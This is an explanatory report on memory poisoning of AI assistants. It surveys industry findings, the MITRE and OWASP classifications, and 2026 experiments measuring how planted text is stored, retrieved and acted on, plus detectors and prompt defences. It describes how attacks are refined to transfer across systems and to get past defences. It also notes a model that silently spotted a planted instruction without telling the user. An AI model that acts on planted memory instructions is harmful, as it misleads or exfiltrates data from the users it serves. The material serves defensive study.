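Microsoft's figures count attempts, not how many people received the links, how many clicked, or how many assistants stored anything. Microsoft published a search that organisations can run to find employees who clicked such links, but it gave no totals, and a click would not prove that a memory had changed. The only stored entry it showed came from its own demonstration with a fictional website. Microsoft also said that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its Copilot assistant no longer occurred.

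The study is therefore good evidence that dozens of companies have tried to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft calls these attempts "real-world cases of AI memory poisoning", which goes further than the evidence because Microsoft did not confirm that any real user's memory changed.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the threat

Microsoft labels the technique AML.T0080, its number in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers any manipulation of an agent's context that persistently changes its behaviour. One subdivision concerns earlier messages in the same thread. The other, *Memory*, concerns entries that last into future chats and includes both direct and indirect prompt injection.

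Microsoft lists memory poisoning under persistence, which MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines as keeping access to a system through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. The category fits because a planted memory remains even after the user changes every password.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says the entry covers the context window and the document collections that an assistant searches for answers, as well as long-term memory. A tampered company handbook in such a collection would count, even if the assistant never saved anything from it to memory.

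### How common the attacks are

Later in 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples came from security researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings, because the companies in that study were advertising, not trying to break into anything. Kasabji's job gives him a good view of criminal activity, but his statement is a professional judgement that isn't based on a count.

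Warnings about the threat can also make it sound more established than it is. The IT Pro article reported a warning from the security company Forcepoint. Its main example, in which an assistant recommends a fake travel company to a passenger with a cancelled flight, is a scenario Forcepoint made up to explain the attack.

On this evidence, promotional attempts are already fairly common and criminal ones are probably still rare. But the lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of attack because, as Kasabji points out, memory poisoning may involve no malware or stolen password for security software to find.

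The known attempts are also the easiest kind to find. All the prompts in Microsoft's study contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft recommends searching for words like these. Such searches would tend to miss weak-signal attacks.

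## From a stored entry to a later action

The demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock showed that a planted memory can change what an assistant does later, but not how often this happens. Several experiments from 2026 measure the frequency. They record whether planted text, once stored, is retrieved in a later session, and whether the assistant then behaves as the attacker wanted.

### What memory systems do to an entry

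The entry that a later session retrieves may differ considerably from the text the attacker wrote, because memory systems process what they store. Yang and colleagues compared five systems in their MemoryDojo benchmark. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each finished session and stores only those facts. A-MEM saves the session as a note, links it to related notes and may revise older notes when a new one arrives. Graphiti also saves the whole session and builds a graph of people, things and their relations, but a search returns only the relations. Letta keeps a core memory that is always in the context window and also has searchable archives. Memora stores extracted facts and links them to records of the original sessions.

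Rewriting can help the attacker by removing any mention of the unknown sender from the entry, but it can also remove the false address. In MemoryDojo, Mem0 kept some recognisable part of the attacker's text in 61 per cent of runs, compared with about 98 per cent or more for each of the other four systems.

A system can also store hostile text and fail to return it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but the relations it later returned did not include it. Memora, by contrast, can return hostile text even when its search finds only a harmless fact, because it adds the session record linked to that fact, which may contain the text. A screen that examined only the facts found by the search would miss the hostile text.

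### Which models store the planted text

Pulipaka and colleagues studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory about the user stays dormant until a later request makes it relevant. They built 700 pairs, each with a document and an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, computer code and patents. The goal in 500 pairs was to influence conversation, for example through a false brand preference or a made-up personal detail. The goal in the other 200 was to influence actions, such as where the assistant sends files.

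In each test, a user asked about the document, and the researchers checked whether the system stored a memory with the attacker's meaning. For all documents and goals, they used the same wording, which an automated search had refined on other models. They tested each of six models both with a memory tool and with a separate memory manager. The table gives the write rates as percentages.

| Model | Tool: behaviour goals | Tool: action goals | Manager: behaviour goals | Manager: action goals |
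|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 82.5 |

These rates are much higher than most of those in MPBench, which filled in fixed templates without refining them. The effect of refinement varied widely between models. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a simpler attack from earlier work, which added a fabricated user review to the document. In the tests with a memory tool and behaviour goals, both GPT models stored the attacker's content in under 5 per cent of these attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. DeepSeek V4 Pro stored it in 79 per cent, so an attacker would need little skill against a model like that.

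Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest write rate in every column. The researchers chose the final wording of the attack by testing candidates on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the wording was not simply aimed at other companies' models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a memory tool and stored nothing for an action goal, it openly refused or flagged the instruction in 61 per cent of cases. The other models did so in at most 15 per cent and usually answered the user's question without mentioning the attack. That still protects the user's stored memory, but the user does not learn that the document is hostile.

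Write rates were lower with a memory manager for every model and both kinds of goal. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a planted claim is then stored only if the assistant includes it in its response and a second model, the manager, extracts it. The write rate also varied 2.6-fold depending on which model was the manager.

Part of the difference between models comes from the software around them. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated how each company displays documents, describes the memory tool and marks untrusted text, then swapped these setups between models. GPT-5.5 stored less in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, so its 99.8 per cent depends partly on the setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained comparatively resistant to action goals even in more permissive setups, which the researchers think may reflect its safety training. For some products they had to rely on leaked or reconstructed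 system prompts, so their setups may not match the real ones exactly.

### Related and unrelated requests

For the later sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the goals, half of each kind, and measured retrieval and use separately from writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored so few of the action goals that they would otherwise have had almost nothing to measure for it. The user's request was on a subject related to the planted entry in half of the sessions and on an unrelated subject in the rest.

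When a separate model chose which entries to retrieve, the system retrieved planted behaviour entries for 90 to 95 per cent of related requests and 3 to 8 per cent of unrelated ones. It retrieved planted action entries for 94 to 98 per cent of related requests and 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones.

A similarity search was less selective because it always returns a fixed number of entries, however poor the match. When it returned 15 entries from a store of 40 to 60, it included planted behaviour entries for 34 to 44 per cent of unrelated requests. Returning only five reduced this to 3 to 6 per cent, but the search still returned the planted action entry for at least 98 per cent of unrelated requests.

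Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between requests for work and stored instructions about work. That is plausible, but the harmless entries came from an earlier dataset, and few of them may have concerned the kinds of task the assistant was doing. If so, few other entries were as relevant as the planted one, and the rate could be lower for someone who uses an assistant mainly at work and so has more stored entries about it.

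The next table gives the use rates in per cent, conditional on retrieval.

| Model | Behaviour: related | Behaviour: unrelated | Action: related | Action: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 0 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 5 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78 | 5 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85 | 6 | 80 | 11 |

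The study's headline range of 60 to 89 per cent comes from the column for related actions. The definitions and results show that this is the rate at which memories are used after they are retrieved, although the introduction describes it as the retrieval rate.

The model that does best at one step may do worse at another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest planted entries, but 69 per cent of the related behaviour entries influenced its responses, a higher share than for either GPT model. GPT-5.4 stored nearly all the planted entries, but more than half of the related behaviour entries did not influence its responses.

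Goals involving data theft show the same reversal. They were among the hardest to get into memory, yet once the entry was in context, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind of action goal. Over related and unrelated requests combined, the rates ranged from 44 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A memory entry saying that the user always wants her exports uploaded to a strange server looks like her own preference, so it seems less suspicious than an instruction inside a patent to upload files there.

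A false memory has the most influence when it could pass for useful background. In the conversations, models often treated an invented health condition, religious practice or money problem as real and adapted their advice to it. They also recommended a planted brand without being asked. The use rate counts any detectable influence, but a language model acting as judge rated the influence strong in 63 to 84 per cent of the affected conversations, depending on the model tested. The judge agreed well with people on whether an assistant had carried out an action, and somewhat less well on how strongly a memory had influenced a conversation.

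Results also varied by field. Assistants followed the planted goal in 27 of 30 tests involving server administration but only 5 of 54 involving social media. These are small samples, and the goals differed between fields.

### The chain from end to end

Pulipaka and colleagues also report how often the whole attack succeeded, from document to changed behaviour. When a separate model chose the entries, the attack succeeded on related requests 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of the time for behaviour goals and 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for action goals, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time for behaviour goals and at most 5 per cent for action goals.

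The 3 per cent almost certainly belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, since an attack cannot succeed more often than the entry is stored. For behaviour goals the models were closer together than their write rates suggest. Multiplying the write rate with a memory tool by the retrieval and use rates gives an approximate end-to-end rate:

GPT-5.4: 0.994 × 0.94 × 0.42 ≈ 0.39

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40

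The results are approximate because the rates come from different samples, but they are close to the bottom of the published range. GPT-5.4 reaches this level by storing nearly everything and using less than half of it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stores less but uses a larger share of it.

The researchers also tried 25 of the attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and Claude running Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. The attacks can therefore work on real products as well as in a test setup. These counts don't measure how often attacks succeed, because the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded. For comparison, Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5 per cent of the action goals in the full experiment.

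### Persistence and propagation

In the sleeper-poisoning experiment, the assistant writes to memory in one session and uses that memory in another. In real use, dozens of sessions may come in between, each adding to memory. MemoryDojo is designed to reproduce this. Yang and colleagues joined office, travel, banking and Slack tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 sessions that share one memory. The researchers add hostile text once, usually in the first session, to something the assistant reads through a tool. They then let the assistant continue with its ordinary tasks and check whether it does what the attacker wanted, such as sending ten dollars to a given account or recommending a certain hotel.

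Hostile text can reach a later session in two ways. In persistence, the system retrieves the entry it wrote in the session where the text appeared. In propagation, it retrieves a different entry that acquired the text afterwards, either a new entry or an older one that was harmless until the system rewrote it.

The false address could easily spread to other memory entries. Suppose the assistant sends a contract to it, and at the end of the session the memory system records where the contract went. This second entry looks like evidence that the first was right. If the user deletes the original entry, the record of the contract still contains the address.

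To avoid copying memories by accident, Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to pass the user's request, the assistant's messages and its tool use to the memory system after each session, but not the memories retrieved for that session. Hostile text in a retrieved memory can therefore spread only if it reappears in the conversation, for example because the assistant acts on it.

All five systems showed both mechanisms. With the plain version of the hostile text, 60 to 82 per cent of the sessions that retrieved any of it retrieved only the original entry. The rest retrieved at least one later entry, usually alongside the original. Yang and colleagues then used an automated search to refine the text for each memory system. This raised the share of retrievals involving a later entry in every system, from a range of 18 to 40 per cent to a range of 37 to 63 per cent.

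One suggestion is that several entries with the same content may make an instruction look like an established requirement. But causation could also run the other way, because a more effective text makes the assistant act more often, and every action leaves another record for the memory system to store. Testing whether the assistant still acts on the original after the copies are deleted would help separate the two explanations.

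### Results by memory system

The next table gives the MemoryDojo results, in per cent, for GPT-5.6 Luna on trajectories within one field of work. The retrieval rate covers all later sessions, including those in runs where the system stored nothing. The use rate covers only sessions that retrieved the hostile text. A run counts as affected if the assistant did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

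| System | Write | Retrieval | Use, given retrieval | Later sessions affected | Runs affected | Sessions affected, refined text | Runs affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 23 | 21 | 46 | 44 | 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 23 | 8 | 25 | 9 | 30 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 24 | 15 | 17 | 46 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 14 | 8 | 15 | 21 | 40 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 24 | 20 | 39 | 30 | 67 |

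With the plain text, four of the five systems had almost the same write and use rates. The large differences in affected sessions therefore come from retrieval. A-MEM returns notes that keep much of the original session, so they usually included the hostile text, while Graphiti's relations usually left it out.

This explanation only partly accounts for the results once the text is refined. Refinement raised Letta's retrieval rate only from 65 to 72 per cent, but raised its use rate after retrieval from 24 to 64 per cent, so it mainly made the text more persuasive rather than easier to find. Refinement had little effect on Graphiti because the relations still left out most of the text.

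The plain text affected few of Letta's runs, but the share of affected sessions was nearly as high as the share of affected runs, which suggests that an attack that succeeded once recurred in almost every later session. This fits Letta's design, because text in its core memory is always in the context window. In the longer trajectories that mix several fields, the share of affected sessions fell with time for the other four systems, but Letta's stayed at about 15 per cent, even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack.

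Most of these tests started with an empty memory, which helps the attacker. Yang and colleagues ran another set in which the memory already held about 50 conversations. The systems stored the hostile text about as often as before but retrieved it much less, because it had to compete with other entries. On the same mixed trajectories, adding the earlier conversations cut Memora's retrieval rate from 74 to 44 per cent and Letta's from 56 to 8 per cent. Letta had no affected sessions, but the attack still affected 45 per cent of Memora's runs at least once. An assistant with a long history therefore seems harder to poison than a new one, though how much harder depends heavily on the memory system.

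To check whether low vulnerability simply reflected poor memory, Yang and colleagues asked a question about the earlier conversations at the end of each run. Graphiti answered 70 per cent of these questions correctly, behind A-MEM at 77 and Memora at 75, but ahead of Letta and Mem0. Its resistance may therefore reduce its recall somewhat, but does not come from forgetting everything.

### An office assistant with a week of work behind it

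Early attacks on memory gave the attacker more access than an outsider would have. In MINJA, which Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker sends the assistant queries that lead it to carry out and save a malicious plan. MINJA was important because it showed that an attacker could poison memory without direct access to the database, but its success rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would work for someone who can only send an email.

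Torres and colleagues designed GhostWriter for that outsider. They simulated an office assistant's working week with 32 emails and calendar events, from which each of five memory systems built its own memory. They then delivered 16 attacks by email or calendar invitation, including the changed address. For each attack, the user later made one ordinary request of the kind the attacker had anticipated. They ran every attack five times on each of four models and focused on messages that stated false facts or made polite requests.

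On average, the systems stored the attacker's content in about 98 per cent of attempts. But most of these systems save every message they process, so the rate is weak evidence of whether a model can recognise an attack. Only Mem0 and ExpeL fell below 100 per cent, and both transform content before storing it.

The use rate, which GhostWriter calls the activation rate, averaged about 60 per cent. Torres and colleagues describe it as activation after retrieval, so it appears to count only cases in which the entry was retrieved. Retrieval succeeded in about 94 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Retrieval was less reliable on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which rewrote the messages less accurately when storing them as memories.

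This use rate is far above the 14 to 24 per cent in MemoryDojo's tests with plain text. Much of the gap comes from the later requests each paper tests. GhostWriter uses a single request that matches the attack, whereas MemoryDojo counts every later session that retrieved the text, whatever the task. With the false address, for example, GhostWriter's approach would test only a request to write to the colleague, while MemoryDojo's would also count unrelated requests that retrieved the address.

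ExpeL had the lowest activation rates for false memories, from 28 to 63 per cent depending on the model. It stores records of past attempts at tasks, and Torres and colleagues think the model treats these as examples rather than as facts it must respect. But when they tried a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, which gives a direct command to be carried out immediately, ExpeL followed it in 92 per cent of cases, while most of the other systems almost never did.

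The systems also stored that standard injection about as often as the GhostWriter messages, but it changed later behaviour in at most 17 per cent of cases, mainly because later requests seldom retrieved it. An attacker can easily get hostile text into memory when a system saves everything, but making that text relevant to later requests takes more work.

In GhostWriter, MemoryOS running on Llama 3.1 8B had a low activation rate, 42 per cent, because it often failed to carry out the user's request at all. It asked for more information or called the wrong tool, which also prevented harmful actions such as sending an email to the wrong person.

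### Attacks on systems the attacker has not seen

An outsider usually doesn't know which memory system or model the victim uses. This would be an obstacle if hostile text had to fit one particular system. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how large an obstacle it is in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. They refined hostile text only on their own copies of several systems, then tried it unchanged on others. Each victim's memory held 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers to the questions asked.

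Their success rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded from end to end. It was 71 to 72 per cent on the combinations of memory system and agent software used to refine the attack, and 63 to 64 per cent on two combinations where both parts were new. Changing the language model and the model used for similarity search made no clear difference, with a rate of 73 to 74 per cent on unseen pairs. When everything changed at once, the rate was 58 to 64 per cent.

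The attacker faces a trade-off, because text fitted more closely to the attacker's own copies succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts on a matching system but in only 46 to 58 per cent on systems that differed. Even so, a developer would gain limited protection from keeping the choice of memory system secret. The tests cover open-source software, and the later questions always concerned the subject the attacker expected, so the rates may not apply to commercial products or to a user's requests in general.

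### Model, memory design and request

The user's request has the clearest effect on whether a model uses a stored entry. In the sleeper-poisoning experiment, every model's use rate was at least 42 percentage points lower for unrelated requests than for related ones, even though the entry was in the context window in both cases. MemoryDojo has the same pattern. When the user moved to a different field of work, the share of sessions in which Memora retrieved the hostile text fell only from 84 to 71 per cent, but its use rate after retrieval fell from 29 to 5 per cent.

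The memory design mainly determines what is stored and what is later retrieved. The best evidence is the comparison of five systems on a single model, where retrieval ranged from 33 to 90 per cent while use of the retrieved entries hardly varied for four of them. Designs that store whole sessions and retrieve a lot of them are the most exposed to injection, but they also recalled the user's true history best.

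The model has most influence when the assistant decides whether to save a planted claim and, later, whether to act on it. Its effect is hard to isolate because Pulipaka and colleagues found that write rates depend partly on the surrounding setup, and Yang and colleagues changed the task model and the memory-processing model together. The combination of model and memory system can also matter more than either alone. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the refined text in every later session but acted on it in only 15 per cent of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it retrieved the text in 72 per cent of sessions and acted on it in 46 per cent of all sessions.

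A developer can choose the model and the memory design, but neither the developer nor the attacker can choose what the user will ask. The attacker can still pick a subject that is bound to come up, such as sending contracts for a user who works in sales.

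## Screening incoming text for planted instructions

Developers can first try to stop a planted memory by screening incoming emails, web pages and documents before the assistant proposes a memory. At this point the screen can check only the incoming text, not what the assistant would save from it.

### Six kinds of check

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
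| Trained classifier | The incoming text | A label or score | Attacks unlike its training examples, and harmless text that resembles them |
| Language model as scanner | The text, with a request to look for planted instructions | A verdict, sometimes with the location of the suspect passage | Hostile text that looks like ordinary information |
| Removal filter | The text | The same text without the parts that look like instructions | It can delete useful sentences or leave part of an attack behind |
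| Marking | The text | The text between labels that call it untrusted | The assistant's model may ignore the labels |
| System-prompt rules | Standing rules about what the assistant may save | The model's own decision to save or not | The model may not follow the rules, or may follow them and lose useful facts |
| Activation probe | Numbers from inside the model as it processes the text | A score | It needs access to the model's internals and may recognise only the kind of attack it was trained on |

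Classifiers, scanners and removal filters are separate programs that a developer can put in front of almost any assistant. Marking and system-prompt rules depend on how well the assistant's own model follows them, so a rule that protects one model may do almost nothing for another.

When a classifier flags an email, the developer has to decide whether to withhold the whole message. A filter that removes only the suspected instructions keeps the rest of the message, but its mistakes are harder to notice. If it wrongly deletes a sentence about a new deadline, the user gets a normal-looking summary with the deadline missing.

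### Four detectors on MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested four defences against prompt injection on attacks and harmless examples from MPBench. PIGuard is a small classifier with 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. CommandSans, with 279 million, removes the parts of a text that it classifies as instructions. DataFilter uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to remove injected text, and PromptArmor uses one with 70 billion to find it. A filter presumably flags a text when it finds something to remove.

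The next table gives the percentage true positive rates for all attacks, strong-signal attacks and weak-signal attacks, and the percentage false positive rates. The last three rows are for versions that the researchers retrained or adapted for memory poisoning.

| Detector | All attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
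| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 5.33 | 48.33 | 46.66 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 8.67 | 72.78 | 43.33 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 2.67 | 74.45 | 42.34 |

PromptArmor did best, but it still missed almost a third of the attacks. It runs on Llama 3.1 70B, which also generated the variable parts of MPBench's attacks, and this may have made the attacks easier or harder for PromptArmor to detect. PIGuard hardly ever flagged harmless text, but it missed six attacks in ten.

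CommandSans flagged harmless texts nearly as often as attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks, so ignoring its flags would have been better than acting on them. One possible reason is that some of MPBench's harmless examples contain information the assistant is supposed to save, which can look like an instruction.

Every original detector's true positive rate fell by about half or more when the attacks changed from strong-signal to weak-signal. PromptArmor's rate fell the most in percentage points, from 84.44 to 42.50 per cent.

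Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining did not meaningfully improve detection and that the weakness is therefore structural. The overall true positive rates mostly support this conclusion. PIGuard's rate rose by about nine percentage points, but it flagged 16 times as many harmless texts, and PromptArmor did slightly worse on both measures.

Two of the results are stronger than this conclusion implies. Retraining cut CommandSans's false positive rate from 45.00 to 8.67 per cent and helped it catch more attacks. Retraining also raised PIGuard's detection rate on weak-signal attacks from 18.34 to 46.66 per cent, so these attacks must contain something that a classifier can learn.

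The retrained classifier may be detecting a real clue in the weak-signal attacks, such as a request to enter a password at an unfamiliar address. It may also be detecting patterns left by the way the researchers made the attacks, since one language model filled in a small set of templates. Testing the classifier on weak-signal attacks written by people would help to distinguish these explanations.

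Nearly all the published rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 300, so the detector test may have used about 300 attacks rather than all 3,240. If so, PromptArmor's six-point fall after adaptation could easily be due to chance, but PIGuard's improvement on weak-signal attacks is too large to be.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A false positive rate depends on which harmless texts the researchers choose. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested several detectors on ordinary text and on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. He works for the company that makes Aegis, one of the systems he tested. Aegis checks text entering memory, but the experiment applies equally to detectors that check text entering a conversation. The table gives some of his results in per cent.

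| Detector | Direct injections flagged | Indirect injections flagged | Ordinary text flagged | NotInject sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 (classifier) | 41.4 | 66.0 | 3.9 | 42.8 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 22.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (language model) | 82.9 | 67.2 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (language model) | 75.7 | 93.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Aegis, fixed rules only | 14.4 | 62.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
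| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The ProtectAI classifier flagged about 4 per cent of ordinary text but 43 per cent of the NotInject sentences. An assistant that uses this classifier could work well for most people and still lose two in five notes about security settings. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning (2026)* reports similar false alarms from a detector that monitors an assistant's later actions. In ordinary sessions, the detector flagged the assistant whenever the assistant recalled a memory and then sent a message.

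A high true positive rate can also result from an incidental feature of the test attacks. With fixed rules only, Aegis caught 155 of the 250 indirect injections. A stage that looks for passwords and other secrets made all 155 detections, because those attacks happened to contain strings that resembled secrets. The rules for recognising injections caught none, so the same attacks without those strings would have passed.

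Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own caught more indirect injections than the full Aegis system that uses it, with the same rate of false alarms on NotInject. This may be because Aegis calls the language model only under certain conditions. The fixed rules are faster, taking tens of microseconds per text, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the trained classifiers. A developer can therefore run them on everything, but they are a poor substitute for the language model.

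### Rules and labels for the assistant's own model

Prompt hardening means adding rules for handling outside text to the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two versions against their sleeper-poisoning attack. The simple version, a few lines long, tells the model to treat instructions in documents as untrusted data and not to update memory from a document unless the user confirms the information.

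An automated method called GEPA produced the other version. It runs a model with a draft of the rules on a mix of attacks and genuine requests to save something. A second language model analyzes the failures and proposes a revised draft. GEPA keeps the drafts that do best and combines drafts that succeed on different cases. The final rules let the assistant save something only when the user asks it to in their own typed message.

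The researchers also tested marking, which they call extreme spotlighting. The software puts labels before and after the document and adds a reminder that the text between the labels is untrusted. A fourth defence combined marking with the simple rules.

The next table gives write rates in per cent for goals that target conversation, on assistants with a memory tool. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the ordinary attack and the second is for an adaptive attack, which is revised with knowledge of the defence.

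| Model | No defence | Simple rules | GEPA rules | Marking | Simple rules and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
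| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

A few lines of simple rules took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.6 per cent to zero but made almost no difference to either GPT model. Marking protected GPT-5.5 well but GPT-5.4 poorly. A developer can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will still work after an upgrade.

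To check that the rules did not stop the assistant from saving what it should, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something about the user. Across six models and both sets of rules, the assistant called its memory tool in 839 of 840 cases, and what it saved matched the request in about 95 per cent.

None of these requests came with a document, so the test could not detect the rules' main drawback: the assistant stops learning from documents and email on its own. That may be a fair tradeoff for a chatbot, but it is a bad one for an office assistant that is supposed to keep up with changes during the week.

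The GEPA rules also prohibit the model from mentioning an injected instruction, so the user may open the same hostile document again with another assistant. In one example that used marking without this rule, Kimi K2.6 identified the planted instruction in its hidden reasoning but still did not tell the user.

### When the attack adapts

For the adaptive attack, the researchers reran their automated search for effective wording with access to the defended prompt. The attack raised Kimi K2.6's write rate under the GEPA rules from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 0.4 to 25.2 per cent in the paper's results table, although the paper's discussion gives 21.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero.

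The pattern was similar for goals that target actions. With the GEPA rules, the adaptive attack raised Kimi K2.6's write rate from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0 to 4.0 per cent.

The GEPA rules were fragile, perhaps because they follow a general rule with a description of how planted instructions typically look. GEPA derived that description from the attacks it had to stop, so an attack that looks different may not match it, even though it breaks the general rule.

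The same thing happened while the researchers were developing the rules. They first optimised the rules against a weak attack, and the best draft behaved correctly in about 22 of 24 test cases. Against a stronger attack with new test cases, that draft behaved correctly in only 6 of 24. A second round of optimisation raised the score to 24 of 24, but that score was measured against the same stronger attack used in the optimisation.

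Marking held up better on Kimi K2.6, where the write rate stayed below 5 per cent under both attacks. Labels don't depend on what an attack looks like, so the attacker may have less to work around. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, the GEPA rules did much better than marking, even against the adapted attack. The obvious next experiment is to combine marking with the GEPA rules.

The adaptive attack was sometimes weaker than the ordinary one. With marking on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, the write rate was 78.8 per cent under the ordinary attack and 67.4 per cent under the adaptive one. The search for new wording does not always find a better attack, so the zeros for Claude and Gemini are strong evidence of resistance to this search but weaker evidence of resistance to a patient attacker.

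The MPBench rates for the four detectors come from a fixed set of attacks. Karunanidhi built an adaptive test for his detectors but did not finish it in time, and he describes his defence results as upper bounds. The same caution applies to the MPBench rates, because an attacker who can test messages against a detector beforehand will send only those that pass.

### How to read the scanner's scores

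Pulipaka and colleagues also tested language models as document scanners. A scanner reads a document before the assistant does and reports whether the document contains a planted instruction. If it reports one, it also quotes the beginning and end of the suspect passage so that other software can remove the passage and keep the rest.

The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the documents with a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones. It correctly located the instruction in 95.5 to 98.5 per cent of cases, depending on the set of documents. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, also raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 67.5 to 85.5 per cent of the documents with a planted instruction and correctly located at most 47 per cent of the instructions.

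These true positive rates are far higher than PromptArmor's on MPBench, although both methods ask a language model to look for planted text. Differences in the attacks probably explain most of the gap. The scanner was tested on 20 fixed templates. Half were attempts to change memory, hidden in places such as web page comments, and half were general attacks such as well-known commands to ignore previous instructions. A capable model was probably trained on many texts like these. The test did not include plain false statements or attacks revised to get past the scanner.

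The location scores also need cautious interpretation because the researchers counted a location as correct if the quoted beginning and end were each more than 50 per cent similar to the real ones. Software that cuts at the quoted points could leave some of the attack in place or remove a harmless sentence next to it.

The zero false positives are encouraging, but even with none in 900 harmless documents, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. It could be higher for documents that legitimately contain instructions, such as software manuals or emails asking a colleague to update a record.

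### How to read the probe's scores

An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Pulipaka and colleagues took 125 documents and made two hostile versions of each, one with the planted instruction at the end and one with it at a random position. They ran the versions through six open-weight models, recorded the activations at each layer, and trained probes to separate the hostile documents from the originals.

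Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hostile document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best type of single-layer probe scored between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model.

A detector needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it does not give the error rate at the one the detector uses. The anomaly detector in *MEMSAD* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.914 against the MINJA attack, but caught only 40 per cent of the attacks at its chosen threshold.

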